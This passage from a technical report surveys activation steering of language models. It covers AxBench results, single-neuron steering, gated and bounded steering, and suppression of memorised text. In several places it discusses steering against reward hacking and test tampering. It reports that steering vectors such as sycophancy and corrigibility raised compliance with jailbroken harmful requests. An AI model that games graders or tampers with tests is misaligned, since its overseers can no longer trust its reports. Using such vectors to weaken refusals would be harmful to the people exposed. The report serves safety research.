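A fairly reliable steering method may still not be worth using if a sentence in the prompt works better. Wu, Arora and colleagues tested this in January 2025 with AxBench, a benchmark that compares ways of making a model include a given concept in its answers. A judge model gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

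On Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, prompting did best, with an average score of about 0.9, and fine-tuning came second. A vector trained by gradient descent scored about 0.54 and the difference in means about 0.24. Directions from sparse autoencoders did worse still. The difference in means was among the best methods for detecting a concept, though, which is another case where detecting a concept is easier than steering with it.

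AxBench mostly tests whether a method can add a topic or kind of text to a model's output, whereas this report is about steering models away from failures. Prompts are good at getting a model to mention a topic. They may work less well for stopping cheating or looping, since a model may cheat despite being told not to and can't stop a loop on instruction.

In May 2025, Wu, Yu and colleagues introduced a training objective that trains a vector both to promote and to suppress a concept. On AxBench, the resulting vectors came much closer to prompting than earlier ones had, but didn't surpass it. When used to suppress a concept, they also kept working under adversarial prompts that overcame written instructions. Meek and colleagues didn't run this test on their steered coding agent. The result makes their argument for steering more plausible, though suppressing a topic is easier to define than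 suppressing reward hacking.

In the 2026 results on failures, steering comes closer to matching prompting than AxBench would suggest, but it rarely beats a good prompt. In the earlier cases, written instructions did about as well as the best vectors on reward hacking and better on household tasks and concealed mistakes. A developer who controls the prompt should probably start with written instructions and add a vector if failures remain.

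Comparisons with fine-tuning are harder to summarise because the two methods have different drawbacks. Fine-tuning doesn't always need more data than steering, as the quick repair of the misaligned GPT-4o showed. But a steering vector is easy to remove or adjust in strength, and fine-tuning can have its own side effects, such as emergent misalignment. In *Four Bridges*, steering and fine-tuning for honesty did about equally well.

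### Steering with single neurons

All of these vectors have to be learned from labelled failures, invented examples or target sentences. In the second part of their work on neurons, published by Anthropic in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tried to steer without such data. A model already contains many fixed vectors, the output columns of its neurons, and the task is to find the right one.

Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons in open models, using the passages that activate each neuron most, automatic descriptions of those passages, and what the neuron contributes to the model's output. Steering with these neurons' columns worked about as well as trained steering methods. The neurons usually detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

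This is surprising, because many researchers had given up on single neurons. A neuron often activates on several unrelated subjects, which would seem to make it too imprecise for steering. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that a neuron's output mixes fewer unrelated concepts than the inputs that activate it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the Gospels. It pushes the model towards the word "John" each time, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A column also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers, so the choice of layer should matter less than it does for an average.

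Steering with a neuron is a faster way to address a new failure because it doesn't require collecting failed attempts. It therefore also can't pick up the length or difficulty of those attempts, as a difference in means can. But to find the neuron, you have to be able to describe the failure, and the model has to have a neuron that writes towards it. Astra's repair of the looping model changed 128 neurons, which it chose using a direction it had already computed from examples. A subtle failure such as gaming a grader may also be spread over many neurons, in which case it could still be easier to start with an average over real failures.

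## Side effects, and steering only when the failure appears

A vector that reduces one failure can also change unrelated behaviour. This can happen because the vector overlaps with a direction the model uses for something else, or because it is applied at the same strength on every prompt, including the many that need no correction.

A steering vector can have side effects even if it overlaps only slightly with the direction for another behaviour. Suppose that moving an activation along (0, 1) makes a model more likely to refuse a request, and that the vector used to prevent some failure is (0.98, −0.2). The two are nearly at right angles, with a cosine of −0.2. But at a strength of 10, the vector moves the activation 9.8 units along the first axis and 2 units away from refusal. If the model was only slightly inclined to refuse, those 2 units could be enough to make it comply.

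### Changes in refusal

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, looked for this effect in six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used contrastive activation addition to build vectors for ordinary behaviours, such as sycophancy, openness and awareness of being a language model, and avoided behaviours tied to refusal. They then gave the steered models 100 harmful requests, with and without standard jailbreak wording, and counted how often the models complied.

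For plain requests, steering usually changed the compliance rate by less than 15 percentage points. With jailbreak wording, the largest changes were a rise of 57 points and a fall of 50. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised compliance, which makes sense because both make a model more agreeable. But steering towards cooperation with other AIs or opposition to LGBTQ rights lowered it, which could not have been predicted from what these behaviours mean.

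A steering vector's angle to the model's refusal direction better predicts its effect on compliance. Li and colleagues computed the refusal direction as the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests, then measured its cosine with each steering vector. In the five models with at least 7 billion parameters, the cosine correlated with the change in compliance at −0.92 to −0.95. Vectors pointing away from refusal raised compliance, and those pointing towards refusal lowered it. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a vector with a cosine of −0.1 would raise compliance by about 18 points more per unit of strength than a perpendicular one. The 3-billion-parameter model showed no such relationship (r = 0.15).

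These correlations are for the jailbreak wording that showed the clearest effect, and their significance levels imply only about nine vectors per model. Li and colleagues also conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap, because their compliance changed more steeply with the cosine. The steeper change may only mean that the larger models' vectors were longer, since a cosine ignores length.

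Li and colleagues tested whether this overlap explains the changes in compliance by subtracting the refusal component from each vector before steering with it. The changes shrank by only 11 to 25% on average, depending on the model, whereas they should have nearly vanished if the overlap explained everything. A developer can therefore use the cosine as a warning that a vector is risky, but removing the overlap does little to make the vector safe. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, or that later layers turn what remains of the vector back into a change along the refusal direction.

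The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights made the Qwen models refuse many more requests, both harmless and harmful.

### Removing the harmful component

Two of the same researchers then used training to find the harmful part of each vector, instead of assuming that it was the refusal direction. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, start with a random unit vector r and remove the steering vector's component along it:

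v* = v − (r·v) r

They rescale v* to the length of v and adjust r by gradient descent. They aim to make the steered model at least as likely as the unsteered one to answer harmful requests with words such as "sorry" or "cannot". Its outputs on prompts about the intended behaviour must stay close to those the original vector produces, and it must not refuse harmless prompts more often. Training gives each constraint more weight when the model breaks it and less when the model satisfies it. This takes about 90 minutes per vector on one graphics processor for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

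Li and Kasneci tested vectors for power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests, averaged over the three behaviours and seven versions of the requests, six of which were jailbreaks.

| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
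| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The learned correction also worked on three kinds of jailbreak that were absent from its training data. Li and Kasneci's claim that compliance was never more than 5 points above the unsteered rate holds only for averages over the three behaviours. In the worst single case, which used Llama's corrigibility vector at a higher strength, compliance still rose by 12.5 points with the correction, compared with 47.2 points with the original vector.

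Safety teams want models to be corrigible, but at the usual strength, the original corrigibility vector raised Llama's average compliance with harmful requests by 18 points. A team that added it to make a model safer could therefore make the model less safe. The corrected vector raised compliance by 1.6 points.

The correction added few side effects. On safe questions that look unsafe, the corrected vectors raised needless refusals by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model, with almost no change on ordinary instructions. On average, they kept 105% of the intended effect on behaviour in the smaller Qwen, 113% in Llama and 88% in the larger Qwen. But the correction repairs only the problems measured during its training. It did not prevent steered Llama's losses on GSM8K, which were 3 to 7 points with the original vectors and 4 to 7 with the corrected ones.

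In both Qwen models, compliance ended up below the unsteered rate. Removing a harmful component should only return compliance to that rate, so it can't fully explain the drop. Since the training rewards extra refusal, the corrected vector might also push the model towards refusal. Reversing the vector's sign should then raise compliance, but in the smaller Qwen it lowered compliance even further, by about 15 points compared with 9. Perhaps these jailbreaks are so fragile that almost any sizeable push stops them from working. Steering with random vectors of the same length would test this.

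The problem also occurs with behaviours unrelated to safety. A vector that only made answers shorter raised the smaller Qwen's compliance by 8 points. A single correction also doesn't suit every vector. Removing the average of the three learned directions from a sycophancy vector cut the rise in compliance from 10.6 points to 4.7, while removing one learned for that vector brought compliance 5.5 points below the unsteered rate. A developer would therefore need a new training run for each vector.

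### Letting a detector set the strength

Even a corrected vector acts on prompts that need no steering. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) steered a model away from the subject of bananas, as a stand-in for toxic content. When they left the steering on while the model continued a fairy tale about an old man in a forest, it wrote "I had to create an instance of the 'User' class". With their selective version at twice the strength, the model continued the fairy tale normally.

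Their method, DSAS, works on top of any other steering method. If T(h) is the activation after ordinary steering, DSAS replaces h with

h′ = (1 − g)h + g T(h), where g = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The gate, g, is a logistic regression's estimate of the probability that the activation comes from a failure. For a fixed push, T(h) = h + s v, so the formula becomes h′ = h + g s v. A token with a gate value of 0.9 gets 90% of the push, and one with 0.05 gets 5%. The cap on the coding agent and the boundary used for honesty also leave some activations unchanged, but each uses the same direction to decide when to steer and to steer. DSAS can use one direction, w, to decide and a different one, v, to steer.

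To train the gate, the researchers used 32 toxic sentences and 32 neutral ones. Nobody had labelled which words made a sentence toxic, so they averaged the activations over each sentence. They then reduced these averages to their five main axes of variation and fitted one classifier per layer. Without this reduction, a classifier with thousands of inputs could separate 64 examples perfectly by chance.

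The test prompts came from a different collection. For each method, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues chose the strength that gave the least toxic output within fixed limits on side effects. Accuracy on MMLU could fall by at most 3%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text could rise by at most 5%. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. The table shows the toxicity that remained.

| Steering | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
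|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Difference in means, always on | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Difference in means, gated | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| Classifier direction, always on | 16.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| Classifier direction, gated | 11.8% | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| Trained scaling and shift, always on | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| Trained scaling and shift, gated | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |

The gate lowered toxicity in all nine comparisons, by 18 to 65%. Gated steering disturbs neutral text less, so the researchers could make it stronger before reaching the limits. Its advantage over other selective methods is less consistent. On the largest model, an earlier method that simply switches steering on or off reached 11.1% toxicity, better than two of the three gated versions.

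Toxic text is also fairly easy to recognise. For reward hacking, where the signs are subtler, Wilhelm and Kao found that constant steering worked better than steering only above a threshold.

### Limiting the push to a normal range

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, also vary the strength from token to token, but without asking whether the failure is present. They collect activations from prompts where the model already behaves as they want, reduce them to their main axes, and mark out the region that contains 95% of them. At each token, the method pushes as far along the steering vector as it can without leaving that region:

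maximise α, subject to D(h + αv) ≤ ε

D is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the average in units of the usual spread along each axis. ε sets the edge of the region. Finding α only requires solving a quadratic equation. If no push reaches the region, the method uses the one that comes closest.

Suppose the region is one-dimensional and runs from 3 to 5. An activation at 1 gets a push of 4 and one at 4.5 gets a push of 0.5, so both end at 5. An activation that was already fine still moves, but not far enough to become abnormal.

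Vogels and colleagues tested this on written answers from six models, with three target behaviours. A score of 1 means steering corrected every answer that lacked the target behaviour. Their method averaged 0.55, compared with 0.32 for a fixed push at strength 1 and 0.27 at strength 1.5. Its text was slightly worse, with an average perplexity of 4.7, compared with 4.3 and 4.6 for the two fixed pushes. Another method, which adapts the strength but has no such limit, often pushed so hard that the text became incoherent, and its perplexity averaged 7.7.

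The limit helps more for some behaviours than others. In the refusal tests, the weaker fixed push steered almost as well (0.84 compared with 0.86) and produced better text. The method's overall lead comes from the other two behaviours, where the fixed push had little effect.

### Memorised training text

Models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data word for word, which can expose private details or copyrighted writing. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) tried to suppress this by steering a model only where it seems to be reciting.

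To find those places, they compare the model with a reference model that knows the language but has seen the passages less often, such as an early checkpoint from the same training run. For each token, they compute

ω = log p(token) − log p_ref(token)

In "Alice's phone number is 555-0142", both models give "is" a high probability, so ω is near zero. Only a model that has memorised the number gives its digits a high probability, so ω is large for the digits. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the top tenth of tokens accounted for 30 to 89% of the total positive ω.

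The method then reads the activation along one vector, u, and writes a correction along another, v:

h′ = h − β(u·h)v if |u·h| > ε, and h′ = h otherwise.

With u = (1, 0), v = (0, 1), β = 0.5 and ε = 2, the activation (3, 1) becomes (3, −0.5), while (1, 1) does not change. Without the threshold, this method would have the same form as the loop repair by Wang, Hsu and colleagues, which uses a "sensing vector".

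Using separate vectors makes sense, since detection and steering often favour different directions. To find both, let q be the gradient of the log-probability of the memorised tokens with respect to an activation. A small change Δ in that activation alters the log-probability by about q·Δ. Here Δ = −β(u·h)v, so the total change over the memorised tokens is about

−β uᵀMv, where M = Σ h qᵀ

The best pair of vectors, u and v, makes uᵀMv largest. Maximising this alone would favour a u that responds strongly to all text, so Zhang and colleagues fix u's average squared response on ordinary tokens at about 1. A standard matrix calculation, singular value decomposition, then gives the best u and v directly. Once they have the two vectors, they no longer need the reference model.

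Removing the threshold, so that the correction applies at every token, shows how much the gate adds. On a small language model, both versions eliminated memorised output, but perplexity was 2.4 to 4.1 points lower with the gate (for example, 59.0 instead of 62.2), an improvement of only 3 to 6%. Even without the gate, the correction shrinks as u·h does, so tokens below the threshold would have received only small corrections. A fixed push, which is the same size at every token, might have done more damage.

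Gated steering is meant to leave ordinary text almost unchanged, but the side effects were greater in larger models. On the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, a research model, the share of test passages that the model recited fell from 89% to 7%, while perplexity rose from 19.5 to 29.2. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter gate, which steers only after two tokens in a row are above the threshold. For these larger models, they used a variant of the formula that counts only the excess over the threshold. Each cell below gives the result with no steering, with the ordinary gate and with the stricter gate.

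| Model and memorised text | Recited | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, web and other text | 67% / 14% / 18% | Perplexity 22.4 / 24.9 / 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths answers | 99.7% / 54% / 85% | Maths accuracy 98% / 78% / 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical texts | 91% / 3% / 60% | Perplexity 1.1 / 20.9 / 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, personal records seen 3 times | 77% / 1% / 35% | Maths accuracy 61% / 22% / 47% |
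| Qwen2.5-7B, personal records seen 8 times | 100% / 84% / 100% | Maths accuracy 60% / 47% / 57% |

(The maths accuracy in the second row covers only questions that the model originally got right.)

The maths row helps to explain the side effects. The gate acted on only about 8% of tokens, but it acted at least once in every test answer and every memorised one. One wrong digit can spoil a whole solution, so for tasks like this, the share of answers that a gate changes is more informative than the share of tokens.

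Counting only exact copies can also overstate the success. At the weakest steering strength on Pythia-2.8B, exact copies fell from 54% to 25%, but inexact outputs with very similar meaning rose from 31% to 36%. The model was evidently rewording some of the text instead of copying it exactly. Stronger steering reduced both kinds of output.

### When the detector misses a failure

A gated push can only correct failures its detector recognises. If the detector gives a new kind of failure a gate value of 0.02, a push of strength 10 shrinks to 0.2, while a fixed push would still apply at full strength.

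Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that a poor classifier does little harm, because one that has learned nothing gives values around 0.5 and the method falls back on ordinary steering. They are right about that case, but a classifier that has learned the known failures well can still be confidently wrong about another. One trained on insults, for instance, might give a politely worded threat a score near zero.

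The earlier cases suggest this risk is real. Jiang, Li and colleagues' cheating detectors were much worse at recognising test tampering when trained without examples of it, and robot failure detectors caught far fewer failures in time on unfamiliar tasks. How often a threshold fires can also depend on the type of text. Zhang and colleagues set one to fire on 10% of tokens in general text, and it fired on 12.7% in chat instructions but only 3.8% in answers full of numbers. The lower rate could be a problem because phone and account numbers are among the things a developer would most want to catch. These rates come from ordinary text, though, so they don't show that the gate misses memorised numbers.

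Constant steering won't necessarily work better than gated steering on a new form of the failure. DSAS uses the same 32 toxic sentences to train the gate and build the steering, so if the gate fails to detect a new form, the steering may not correct it even when applied. A useful experiment would be to build both from some forms of a failure, then compare gated and constant steering on a form that was left out.

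Until there are results of that kind, a developer could combine the two:

h′ = h + (s₀ + g s₁)v

An unrecognised failure would then still get the small constant push s₀, but so would every ordinary prompt and every harmful request the model should refuse. The developer would need to check that s₀ is too weak to change those refusals.
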